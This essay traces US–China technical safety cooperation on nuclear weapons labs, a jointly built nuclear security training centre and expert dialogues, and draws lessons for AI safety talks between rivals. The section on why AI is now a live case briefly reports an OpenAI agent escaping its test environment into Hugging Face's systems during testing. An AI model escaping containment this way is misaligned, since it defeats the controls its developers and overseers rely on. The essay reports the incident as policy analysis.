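# What past US–China technical safety cooperation suggests for AI safety engagement

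## Safety cooperation between rivals: the background

The United States and China jointly built a training centre for nuclear security staff in Beijing's Fangshan District. China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center (SNSTC) has run it since it opened in 2016, and still teaches people from across the Asia-Pacific to detect intruders, test security equipment and stop smugglers. The centre no longer hosts official US–China work because, according to Simon Thorpe, a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, the channels between the two governments are no longer working.

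The centre is a product of technical safety cooperation, meaning joint work by engineers, scientists or regulators of two countries to prevent accidents, theft or misuse of a technology. Over the past half century, Americans and Chinese have done such work on reactors, nuclear material, dangerous pathogens and aircraft, while their governments competed in most other fields. Political crises repeatedly interrupted the work, and only some arrangements lasted. The questions here are which ones lasted, why, and whether the same reasons apply to artificial intelligence (AI), which the two governments have only begun to discuss.

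Technical safety cooperation excludes a good deal of diplomacy. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) distinguish collaboration, in which parties pursue a goal jointly, from coordination, in which they acknowledge common aims and then act in parallel. They give as an example of coordination a statement on AI that ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed in Seoul, and as an example of collaboration a joint testing exercise by the British and American AI safety institutes. Only the testing exercise would count as technical safety cooperation.

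### Why a state would help a rival be safer

Fallout from a nuclear accident can drift across borders, and nuclear material stolen from a badly guarded store can turn up anywhere. From 1981, American experts helped China build a civilian nuclear safety regulator almost from scratch. Yanliang Pan, in a history of the two countries' nuclear ties for *The Foreign Service Journal*, explains the motive with the saying that "a nuclear accident anywhere is a nuclear accident everywhere." Pan adds that the United States is more secure when the Chinese government keeps full control of its warheads and of the material that could go into new ones.

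An accident can also look like an attack. This is an old worry in nuclear affairs, and *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) extends it to AI. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, describes an AI system that issues a false warning, misclassifies what it detects or takes an unintended action in cyberspace. The rival government, which has little time or information and is already distrustful, may retaliate against what was only a malfunction. A state that fears this outcome therefore has a selfish interest in its rival's systems being well engineered.

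The United States acted on that interest in the early 1960s when, according to Bucknall and colleagues, it shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that block the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. This was possible because both sides saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons themselves.

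Rivals also cooperate for other reasons. Governments cannot manage some risks alone, such as criminal groups that move money across borders. Some arrangements make a rival's behaviour more predictable. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. States also share some projects that cost more than one state wants to pay, as American and Russian agencies did with a space station. Companies and scientists often cooperate for reasons that have little to do with geopolitics, such as access to a market or to a colleague with rare expertise.

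The country providing help may also learn from the cooperation. China was the first country to build the AP1000, a reactor that the American company Westinghouse had failed to sell elsewhere. Pan notes that lessons from licensing and building it there informed the later American project at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

### Why it might refuse

The first fear is that cooperation will expose secrets. It is hard for either side to help protect the other's systems without learning how they work. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a joint study of how AI might be used to attack a country's digital infrastructure. To estimate the danger well, the researchers would need to know that infrastructure in detail, including its weak points. The nuclear record gives this fear some support. According to the US Justice Department, Chinese hackers broke into Westinghouse's systems while the company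 was negotiating a legal transfer of technology to China. Joint work also gives a partner the chance to do deliberate harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides will use.

Safety cooperation can also strengthen a rival, because some safety techniques make a technology more capable, an effect known in AI as capability spillover. A standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like those they prefer. Developers use it to make models safer, but it also makes them more useful. A government that leads in a field will worry about this most when its rival gains more from the joint work than it does. Pan reports that American officials had a similar concern about reactors, fearing that China might adapt civilian power technology to drive naval vessels.

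Safety help can also lead the recipient to take more risks, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. A government with dependable locks on its warheads may spread the warheads over more bases or keep more of them ready to fire. An AI company with better safeguards may release a system it would otherwise have held back, and Bucknall and colleagues list greater suitability for deployment among the side effects of safety research. This objection is difficult to test because nobody can observe what the recipient would have done without the help. It seems weakest where the recipient intends to deploy the technology anyway, because the choice is then between a safer deployment and a more dangerous one.

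The last obstacle is domestic politics. Officials have to defend meeting with a rival, and the benefit they can point to is an accident that did not happen. Thorpe observes that once relations sour, any diplomatic event can become a contest, even one unrelated to the dispute. Researchers face a smaller version of this problem. Xiao writes that they need places to talk without fearing that taking part will later make travel or academic exchange harder.

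One response is to keep the help general. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, accepts that the United States may want safer competitors out of self-interest. But it recommends that the United States consider avoiding technical matters and work on subjects such as incident reporting and protocols for managing risk. This lowers the chance of a leak, but it may also make the help less valuable because of how expertise is transferred.

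### How expertise travels

Much of what a safety engineer knows is tacit knowledge, which cannot be fully written down and passes only through repeated contact between practitioners. A manual can state how often to test an alarm, but it is much harder to write down how an experienced inspector tells a harmless fault from a dangerous one. Newcomers learn that by working beside someone who can already do it.

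American nuclear assistance to China relied heavily on this kind of learning. Pan writes that by the late 1980s, Chinese safety and security specialists were spending months, sometimes years, at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the national laboratories. They returned to senior posts in China and put American practices into effect there. Such placements are slow and give foreign specialists regular contact with sensitive institutions, so the most effective form of help is often the one security services like least. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding's theory of safety assistance between rivals centers on this difficulty.

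Experts can sometimes meet when officials cannot. Track II dialogues are talks between people who do not speak for their governments, usually academics, former officials and leaders of nongovernmental organisations, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026). Participants can get to know their counterparts and explore a subject without committing anyone, but they cannot sign an agreement or open a facility to inspectors. RAND's analysts, looking back at the permissive action links, found that a record of engagement between specialists can be critical to later cooperation. This is perhaps the best argument for continuing such talks when they produce little.

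Track II talks are unofficial but not fully independent of politics, because the experts still need money, visas and an employer who does not object. One dialogue on nuclear weapons that had run for about two decades stalled after the first Trump administration withdrew its funding in 2019, according to Dawn's *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan*.

### What it means for cooperation to survive

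It is too crude to ask whether an arrangement survived a political rupture, because different parts of it can meet different fates. Three counts are worth keeping apart:

- capability: whether the trained people, equipment and rules that the arrangement produced are still in use;
- contact: whether experts from the two countries still meet and exchange views;
- official joint work: whether the two governments still carry out projects together.

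The centre outside Beijing has succeeded in building capability and maintaining contact, but not in sustaining official joint work. Its courses continue, and it hosted a track II dialogue on nuclear security in July 2026. However, strategic competition has "derailed official engagement", according to NTI.

A capability that outlasts the cooperation behind it may stop serving the country that helped create it. In the 1990s, under American diplomatic pressure and with American technical help, China set up controls on exports with both civilian and military uses to keep nuclear technology from spreading. Pan points out that the Chinese government has since used the same system to threaten the United States with restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals that electronics manufacturers need. The cooperation still counts as a success if the measure is whether the capability survived.

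### The ruptures

Seven breaks in relations since 1989 have tested what the two countries built.

- June 1989: Chinese troops crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square. President George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales and high-level official contacts, and Congress added sanctions that also blocked civil nuclear trade.
- May 1999: during NATO's air war over Kosovo, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Less than three weeks later a committee of the House of Representatives under Christopher Cox published the Cox Report, in which its members accused China of stealing American nuclear weapon designs.
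- 2018: the Trump administration imposed tariffs on Chinese goods. Citing technology theft and military diversion, it also heavily restricted civil nuclear exports to China, which ended, among other projects, a plan by Bill Gates's company TerraPower to build its first reactor there.
- 2020: the COVID-19 pandemic stopped travel. The track II dialogue on nuclear security, which had begun in 2018, did not meet in person again until January 2024, as NTI records.
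- August 2022: after Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), cancelled three sets of military talks. It also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on counternarcotics, transnational crime, legal assistance in criminal cases and the return of illegal immigrants.
- February 2023: an American fighter shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had crossed the United States. Secretary of State Antony Blinken had already put off a visit to Beijing because of it.
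- 2025: President Trump escalated a trade war, and China answered the American tariffs with export controls on rare earths. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) of May announced a first agreement to bring tariffs down, reached in Geneva. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on a wider deal that autumn counted the effective end of the rare-earth controls among China's commitments. In September 2026 American officials were still pressing for shipments to return to normal, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

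These events disrupted cooperation in different ways. In 2022 the Chinese government stopped eight specific items of cooperation, none of which was nuclear security, public health or aviation safety. In 2018 the American government changed its export rules, which directly affected companies and laboratories. The pandemic stopped the meetings through which people pass on tacit knowledge, without any decision against cooperation. Since 2018 the disruptions have come so close together that it is often impossible to tell which one ended a given project. For example, an exchange may have lapsed in 2020 because of the pandemic or because of a decision made two years earlier.

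### Why AI is now a live case

The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and their researchers already collaborate more than those of any other two countries, as Bucknall and colleagues note. Their governments have cooperated far less. Officials held a dialogue on AI in May 2024 but, Xiao writes, did not hold another for more than two years, while incidents with advanced systems multiplied. In one incident, an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A Chinese model from the company Z.ai helped to contain it. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to open a direct line for AI incidents and to hold a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, which uses the Trump administration's name for all AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"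 dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the countries would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Ng reported the same day that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

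The United States and China are much closer in AI today than they were in nuclear science in the 1970s. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Siegfried Hecker (2026) recalls that China had come late to nuclear science, power and safety and was eager to learn, while the United States was pre-eminent in all three. Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and led its exchanges with Chinese scientists in the 1990s. When the company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, according to Xiao, Silicon Valley was shocked at how close Chinese models had come. A government that helps a near-equal can less easily give up part of its lead, but it also stands to learn more in return.

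## Exchanges between nuclear weapons laboratories, and why some techniques were withheld

About twenty years after American officials described permissive action links to the Soviet Union, Chinese weapons scientists asked Harold Agnew for help with the same technology. Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, was visiting China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. Hecker, who dates the visit to 1980 in one passage and 1982 in another, writes that Agnew took the request back to Washington. Officials at the Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, refused because they believed the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

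The legal argument based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty was weaker than it sounds. The treaty forbids nuclear-armed members from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons, but it counts China as nuclear-armed because China tested a device in 1964, before the treaty's 1967 cutoff. American secrecy law, which restricts sharing weapon design information with any foreign country, was probably the bigger obstacle.

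### Locks and sensors

The first permissive action links were little more than combination locks on the arming equipment, which kept the weapon from working until someone entered a code. An engineer could explain the principle in a few sentences, and a competent foreign laboratory could then build its own. Later versions are electronic, use longer codes, and shut down after a few wrong attempts. Designers bury them in the warhead so that a thief cannot simply wire around them. To design one well, engineers must know where the firing circuits run, which parts an intruder with tools could reach, and how the components will behave after decades in storage.

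An environmental sensing device guards against accidents by keeping a weapon from arming until it has been through the physical conditions of its intended use. A missile warhead undergoes strong acceleration for a minute or more, then near-weightlessness, then violent braking as it re-enters the atmosphere, whereas a warhead that falls off a truck gets one short jolt. The simplest version is a switch that closes only after enough acceleration has lasted long enough. A more complex one checks several measurements in sequence and sends the rest of the weapon a distinctive signal that a fire or lightning strike is very unlikely to produce. Engineers have to match the device to the flight of a particular missile, so anyone who helps adjust it also learns how that missile flies.

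### Ding's explanation

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that much of the reason the United States shared such techniques with some rivals and withheld them from others is how difficult each technique was to pass on. Motive alone does not explain these decisions, since governments often refuse to help even when they have good reason to want a rival's arsenal secure.

A supplier can share simple devices, such as the early locks, by explaining the idea. Complex devices depend on a good deal of tacit knowledge about how parts fail and how to test them. They are also part of the weapon, so the supplier's engineers would have to learn about the recipient's warhead to advise on where a lock should go, and reveal something about their own warhead to explain their choices fully.

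The supplier fears leaking secrets or strengthening a rival, and the recipient fears that the device may contain a backdoor, a hidden feature that would let the supplier disable the weapon or spy on it. The recipient cannot easily rule this out in a sealed component that somebody else made. Regular contact between engineers reduces these fears. It passes on tacit knowledge, shows each side what the other is free to discuss, and gives people time to judge whether their counterparts are interested in safety or in secrets. Ding therefore expects rivals to share complex devices only where their engineers already have such contact, but to share simple ones even without it. The same considerations apply to AI safety techniques, some of which are also hard to separate from the systems they protect.

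He compares four cases, with the United States as the potential supplier in each.

| Recipient | Period | Technique | Contact between engineers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | simple | little | shared |
| China | 1990–99 | complex | too little | withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | complex | little | withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | complex | regular | shared |

The Americans could convey the basic idea of the lock to the Soviets without any joint engineering. After the Soviet collapse, American and Russian weapons scientists were already visiting each other's laboratories when their governments agreed in December 1994 to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the United States became much more anxious about them after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States helped Pakistan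 with training and with equipment for guarding sites but withheld its advanced locks. Pakistani officials suspected that an American device might contain a hidden switch to disable their warheads.

### China's weapons scientists and Los Alamos

The Chinese case has the best first-hand documentation, because Hecker took part in it. The central figure on the Chinese side was Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with close but little-known ties to the weapons programme. Yang first came to Los Alamos in 1978 with a scientific delegation and later arranged Agnew's trip to Lop Nur. In 1988 he returned with five scientists from the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's warheads. One of them was Yu Min, known as the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb. The Tiananmen crackdown delayed a return visit to Lop Nur from 1989 to June 1990.

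Hecker made his own first trip to China in March 1994. He had just seen the Soviet collapse put Russian nuclear material at risk and wanted to know whether China's was any safer. At the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research centre near Beijing, he found safety and security practices "lax or non-existent". That spring he and his colleagues concluded in a paper for Charles Curtis, the under secretary of energy, that China had built its weapons mainly for reliability and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design property that prevents a significant nuclear yield if the conventional explosive accidentally goes off at any single point. They also seemed to lack the less sensitive explosives that make such an accident unlikely.

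American designers knew a great deal about these problems, and the Chinese wanted to discuss them. When Hecker went back in October 1994 with four colleagues, his hosts at CAEP said they were particularly interested in working together to make weapons intrinsically safer. Hecker recommended to Curtis a joint programme covering weapons safety, basic science, nonproliferation and the conversion of defence work to civilian uses.

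Washington did not accept most of this. The State Department limited the initial work to nonproliferation and nuclear safeguards (the measurement and record-keeping that show whether any material is missing). Officials from six agencies and offices supervised the laboratories. Curtis was supportive, but according to Hecker most others in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Los Alamos could not follow up on the research discussed in October, and it lost the close ties to Chinese weapons designers that earlier visits had built.

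Accounts differ on who started the exchange. Nancy Prindle managed the China projects at Sandia, one of the three American weapons laboratories. Her paper *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998) traces the exchange to a July 1994 letter in which Robert Einhorn, a deputy assistant secretary of state, asked the Department of Energy to establish scientific contacts with China. Hecker replies that it "wasn't quite that simple", since the letter authorised something that scientists had been working towards for more than a decade. The difference matters for Ding's argument because contact between the scientists came first and the official programme then narrowed it.

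### What the exchange taught

The two sides held workshops from 1996 and began joint projects in 1997. Prindle stresses that the programme was modest compared with its Russian counterpart. It had far less money, none of which went to China, and each side paid for its own contribution. The scientists described their work as unofficial, although both governments watched it closely.

The main project was a demonstration of how to protect and account for nuclear material, which the laboratories staged at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in mid-1998. The Chinese supplied a vault-like room, real nuclear material and the measuring instruments, including counters that detect neutrons from a sealed container so that inspectors can estimate its contents without opening it. The Americans supplied intrusion sensors, a computer to display alarms and control entry, and accounting software. The purpose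 was to show Chinese officials how these parts work together. Guards can use sensors to detect someone entering a store, but an employee who takes out small amounts over months can be detected only by checking measurements against good records.

Scientists from CAEP, Los Alamos and Sandia had first spent time at each other's institutions to write the technical specifications together. Tacit knowledge passes through this kind of contact, which in this case concerned a vault rather than a warhead.

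A second strand dealt with export controls. At a workshop in August 1997, the Americans explained to CAEP how weapons scientists help their government decide which goods to control, review licence applications and train customs officers. Prindle reports that eighteen people travelled 28 hours from CAEP's main site in Sichuan to attend. In the same week China's State Council, or cabinet, issued new rules to control nuclear weapon technology. The workshop reached people whose expertise the government would need to apply those rules, though it is very unlikely to have led to the rules themselves, which came out while it was under way. A CAEP representative said afterwards that the government would have to listen to its weapons experts, since they knew which technologies were critical.

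The third subject was verification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which both countries signed in 1996. Scientists compared computer models that trace airborne radioactivity back to its source. The Americans also proposed a joint study of the tremors from mining, which a monitoring network has to distinguish from those of a nuclear test. CAEP declined because it considered the work outside its remit. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests also declined. According to Prindle, it feared that the data might help outsiders calculate the yields of past tests.

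### What the visitors saw

Pan writes that Yang arranged for American scientists and intelligence staff to visit nearly all of the facilities in China's weapons complex, and that what they learned about the geology and depth of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely. Agnew had already brought rock samples back from Lop Nur for Los Alamos to analyse.

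Danny Stillman led the intelligence division at Los Alamos from 1978 to January 1992 and retired in November 1993, according to his court filing, *Declaration of Danny B. Stillman* (2001). *The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs* (Coll, 2001) reports that he made nine trips to China between the spring of 1990 and the summer of 1999. He interviewed weapons designers, photographed facilities and collected the names of more than 2,000 scientists. When he tried to publish his findings, the Central Intelligence Agency objected to about 15 percent of the manuscript, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

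Hecker notes that only two of the five Americans who went to Lop Nur in 1990 were full-fledged weapons scientists. The other three had ties to foreign intelligence analysis, and their Chinese hosts knew this. He believes the Chinese were less interested in particular American designs than in how American laboratories recruited people, organised research and connected experiments to computer models. They opened their own sites partly to build a relationship with those laboratories.

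The access was not equal. Chinese weapons officials visiting the United States in February 1994 asked to see the Nevada Test Site, in return for the 1990 visit to Lop Nur, but the Department of Energy refused. The Americans did not see everything either. CAEP tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur on 7 October 1994, the week Hecker's group was at its headquarters, and Hecker did not know about the test at the time.

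### How the Cox Report ended it

In 1995 an informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information on the W88, the warhead on American submarine missiles. In 1998 Christopher Cox's House committee, set up to examine the transfer of satellite and missile technology, widened its inquiry to cover the weapons laboratories. *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design*, a summary of the committee's findings, lists "extensive interactions" with laboratory scientists among the methods China had allegedly used to obtain classified information on all the most advanced American thermonuclear warheads.

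This was an accusation against scientific contact itself, and people at the laboratories disputed it. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), a paper from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, replied that elaborate controls had governed the exchange from the start. Livermore was defending its own programme, but its account fits with Hecker's complaint that there had been too much supervision. The informant also appeared in 1995, before the first workshop, so whatever China knew about the W88 by then must have come from somewhere other than the exchange. The timing does not rule out the looser visits of the 1980s as a source, although Hecker writes that nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

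A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded in April 1999 that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. The panel thought Chinese designers had more likely used the information to guide their own designs than to copy American ones. It also urged the government to weigh the value of scientific contacts before giving them up. Hecker says that Washington, especially Congress, ignored this advice.

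China's government responded publicly to the Cox Report on 31 May 1999, when its State Council invited television crews to watch a man download technical details of American warheads from the internet (Laris, 1999, *Chinese Surfer Downloads U.S. Nuclear Data*). China also cut off contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years, while American agencies and members of Congress strongly discouraged their own scientists from seeking it. The bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade earlier in May could make it hard to tell which event caused the break, but China's later requests point to the Cox Report.

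By late 2003 relations had improved, and Linton Brooks, who headed the American nuclear weapons agency, wrote to propose restarting the exchanges. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Brooks could get the Bush administration to agree to the first statement but not the second, because officials who accepted the Cox Report did not believe that the United States had gained anything. Hu Side, a former director of CAEP, told Hecker that Qian would not give way because the Chinese public had generally believed the report too. Scientists who had spent their careers building China's weapons found that even their relatives thought they had stolen the designs.

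Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration would put Qian's two conditions in writing. In 2014 Lora Saalman, of the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, still saw more reluctance on the Chinese side than on the American, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). Hui Zhang, a physicist at Harvard, proposed restarting the exchanges with less sensitive subjects and wanted Chinese specialists to watch the mock attacks that test the guards at American civilian nuclear sites. Michael Auslin of the American Enterprise Institute replied that letting them watch would reveal how the United States plans to defend those sites. Both men were responding to the same feature of the mock attacks, which are worth watching because they show where the defences are weak.

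Civilian cooperation recovered much better. American regulators never stopped working with their Chinese counterparts, and in May 2005 Los Alamos led another demonstration of material protection at the China Institute of Atomic Energy. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at eleven facilities that held radioactive material. This work led to the jointly built training centre near Beijing. Hecker believes that some of the improvements reached the weapons sites through Chinese civilian colleagues, but he cannot say how much, because the Americans had lost direct contact.

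### Wide access, little joint engineering

Ding finds that American and Chinese engineers had too little contact in the 1990s to transfer a complex device, while Pan describes American access to almost every important site. Both can be right because they describe different activities. Most of the visits Pan describes were tours, often by intelligence professionals, and information flowed mainly from China to the United States. Transferring a complex lock would have required American designers to share knowledge with Chinese designers over years of work on the same problem.

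The visits began around 1980, but joint projects ran only from 1997 to 1999 and did not involve warheads. Hu told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of CAEP's 20,000 employees worked on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, so the permitted cooperation involved a very small part of the institution. By then even tours had become rare. The Stanley Foundation's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* reports that participants at an October 2014 meeting of experts noted that cooperation had involved only a few visits to Chinese sites with weapons-usable material.

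### How far the theory holds

The pattern in Ding's four cases is clear, but it rests on little evidence. Russia is the only case in which a complex technique went to a rival, and it differed from China in more than the amount of contact. Its nuclear complex was in turmoil after 1991, which gave the United States an urgent reason to help. Russia was also close to an equal, since the Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, while China had carried out about 45. American help would therefore have taught Chinese designers more than Russian ones, and American officials had more reason to worry about what China would do with it.

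It is also hard to treat contact as an independent cause. In 1994 Chinese weapons scientists wanted to discuss weapon safety, and so did the director of Los Alamos, but American officials decided against it, largely because they distrusted China. That distrust limited contact, and it could have blocked a transfer of safety devices even if the engineers had known each other for years. In this case the lack of contact seems to be at least partly a result of the political motives that Ding wants to set aside.

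The exchange did not restart after 2003, even though Hu and Hecker trusted each other and senior officials on both sides favoured a new programme. A dispute over two sentences in a letter prevented it. Trust between engineers may be necessary for this kind of work, but it did not give them the authority to restart the exchange.

Whether the refusal of Agnew's request fits Ding's theory depends on what the Chinese wanted, which Hecker does not report exactly. If they wanted only the basic idea of a coded lock, the theory implies that the Americans should have been able to share it, as they had with the Soviet Union. But the idea had been public for years by 1980, so the Chinese presumably wanted engineering help, in which case the refusal fits the theory.

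All four cases also involve the same supplier, the United States, with the same secrecy laws and the same Congress. Another supplier may have treated China differently. Russian and Chinese weapons institutes began working together in 1992 and, Hecker finds, were still doing so in 2020. In their 1994 paper, he and his colleagues suggested that China might already have received help with permissive action links from Russia, but this can't be confirmed or ruled out from the open record. If Russia did help, that would be a second case of a complex safety device passing between nuclear powers whose engineers were in regular contact, though by then Russia and China were hardly rivals in the way that China and the United States were.

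## A jointly built nuclear security centre and jointly converted reactors

The weapons laboratories never resumed their exchange, but the two countries' civilian nuclear agencies later built something much larger together, a nuclear security training centre in China. Barack Obama and Hu Jintao announced the Centre of Excellence (COE) in April 2010, at the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington. Its purpose was to train guards, inspectors and plant operators to protect nuclear material. Several other countries at the summit pledged their own training centres.

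China had come to nuclear security late. Zhao (2016), in *China Has High Stakes in Promoting Nuclear Security Cooperation*, explains that Chinese security thinking had long centred on threats from other states. That changed as terrorism grew at home and abroad and China began the world's most ambitious reactor-building programme. Hui Zhang (2016), in *China's Nuclear Security*, adds a diplomatic motive: Chinese leaders wanted to show that their country was responsible and could lead.

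### Who paid and who built

The two governments signed a memorandum in January 2011. That November the China Atomic Energy Authority, which oversees both civilian and military nuclear sites, set up SNSTC to build and run the centre. In *Technical Cooperation in U.S* (2011), Arian Pregenzer of the Sandia laboratory expected construction to start in 2012, but the two sides did not break ground until October 2013. Construction finished in December 2015, and the centre opened on 18 March 2016, two weeks before the last of the summits.

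China paid 65 percent of the centre's cost and the United States 35 percent, according to *Nuclear training center on display* (Dong, 2016). The American share in dollars is less certain. An unnamed official told The Washington Times (2013) that the United States would spend $10 million, and the Energy Department did not immediately comment.

According to Zhang, the US Energy Department supplied equipment for teaching people to guard and account for nuclear material. The Pentagon supplied a laboratory for testing equipment in harsh conditions, a mock emergency operations centre and a training facility for armed response teams. China did everything else, including running the centre once it was built, so the centre never needed American money to stay open.

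Specialists from Sandia, Los Alamos and two other US national laboratories contributed equipment and expertise to the centre, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Chinese nuclear security center opens with help from Sandia Labs*. Pregenzer notes that the designers based the testing facilities largely on those at Sandia, and that experts from both countries were already working closely on the design in 2011. China's weapons laboratories, unlike their American counterparts, did not formally take part, although Zhang reports that some of their staff came to joint workshops as individuals.

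### What the centre contains and teaches

The site covers 53,300 square metres, about 35 kilometres southwest of central Beijing. *Introduction to China-US Center of Excellence (COE) on Nuclear Security* (Gu, 2016) lists its equipment. In one laboratory, technicians analyse uranium and plutonium samples with mass spectrometers, which separate atoms by weight to show how enriched a sample is. In another, they measure items without opening them. For example, they can estimate how much plutonium a container holds from the heat the plutonium gives off as it decays.

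In a third laboratory, staff test the durability of security equipment by shaking it, blasting it with sand, spraying it with salt mist and exposing it to lamps that imitate years of sunlight. They do this because a sensor that works well indoors may fail on a desert fence or a damp coast. Outside are a test perimeter for intrusion detectors, a mock storage bunker and a system for practising the protection of nuclear material on trains. Response teams have 3,600 square metres for shooting and tactical training.

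The main idea behind the physical protection courses, as Sandia's engineers put it, is that intruders must need more time to steal material or sabotage a plant than guards need to stop them. Suppose a fence sensor detects intruders who then need eight minutes to reach a vault and cut it open. If the guards take ten minutes to arrive, the system has failed, however good the sensor is. The designer can add barriers or station the guards closer. If the first alarm comes from the vault door instead of the fence, the intruders have already used most of their eight minutes before the guards are alerted.

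Trainees practise on a mock plant for processing nuclear material. Sandia and SNSTC staff designed its protection system together. Trainees can look for the plant's weak points, attack it and try to falsify its records without learning anything about a real plant. This avoids Auslin's objection to letting Chinese specialists watch mock attacks at American sites. Engineers could pass on tacit knowledge at the centre because the facility they had built contained few secrets.

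China needed this training. Zhang found in 2016 that no Chinese regulation required realistic mock attacks at nuclear facilities, and that the accounting at plants handling nuclear material in bulk might miss an employee stealing a little at a time. Many Chinese experts doubted that there was a credible threat. At some enrichment facilities, guards had switched off the detectors at the gates to keep them from wearing out. A course might have helped there by convincing the guards that theft was possible, but better detectors would not have.

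The centre has the capacity to train about 2,000 people a year from China and other Asia-Pacific countries, according to Xinhua's *China-US nuclear security center goes online* (2016). Attendance figures are available for another joint project, a centre the two countries set up to teach Chinese customs officers to detect radioactive material. Liu (2017), in *Pressing Global Nuclear Security Problems and China’s Response*, counts 45 courses there for more than 1,280 Chinese and foreign officials.

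### After the opening

Both governments expected to keep working together. They signed a further agreement on nuclear security in September 2015 and planned yearly talks, and Liu records that vice-ministers held the first round in February 2016. Dong reports that at the summit that spring the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, predicted "a terrific ongoing partnership" in which American laboratories would help with training and technology. The cooperation did continue for a while. The year after the centre opened, three chemists and analysts from Oak Ridge and one author from SNSTC wrote about it together (Giaquinto, Hexel and colleagues, 2017).

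Official engagement has since stopped, though neither NTI nor Thorpe gives a date. Thorpe thinks the two governments would find it exceedingly difficult to build a similar facility today. The courses have continued because SNSTC runs them.

The track II dialogue that began in 2018 has also continued. NTI organises it with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) and SNSTC, a government technical centre whose deputy director, Wang Yuqing, gave an opening speech at the latest meeting. Through the dialogue, Chinese officials who run nuclear security training can still hear from American specialists.

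### What the experts agreed in July 2026

The latest meeting took place at the centre on 28 and 29 July 2026, and AI was one of its three themes. According to Thorpe, participants thought AI could help planners test nuclear sites' defences against more realistic threats and help operators keep better track of nuclear material, particularly in transit. NTI also lists intrusion detection as a use. Participants also worried about cyberattacks that use AI, machine error and staff relying too much on models.

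They agreed that humans should remain involved at every stage when a nuclear facility deploys AI or uses it to make decisions. They also agreed that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear work, should have the money and authority to govern how AI is used in nuclear security, and that countries new to nuclear technology should prioritize AI safety training.

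None of this binds either government, and some points require more than others. Keeping humans involved is easy to endorse because it doesn't specify what the human does. A guard who approves every alarm a model raises and ignores everything else is technically involved but adds very little. The IAEA would need funds from its member states, which the experts cannot promise. The training looks the most practical, since SNSTC already teaches staff from other Asian countries and could add a course on AI without American help.

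Some of the experts' other conclusions were less comfortable for industry or government. They thought that small modular reactors, which companies hope to make cheaply in factories, would need extra protection that would cancel many of the savings. They wanted more countries to join and apply the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, the only legally binding treaty on guarding such material. Its members will review it in 2027. Both delegations also insisted that militaries should never strike nuclear facilities. American aircraft had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, so the American experts were clearly not repeating their government's position.

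### Replacing weapons-grade fuel in research reactors

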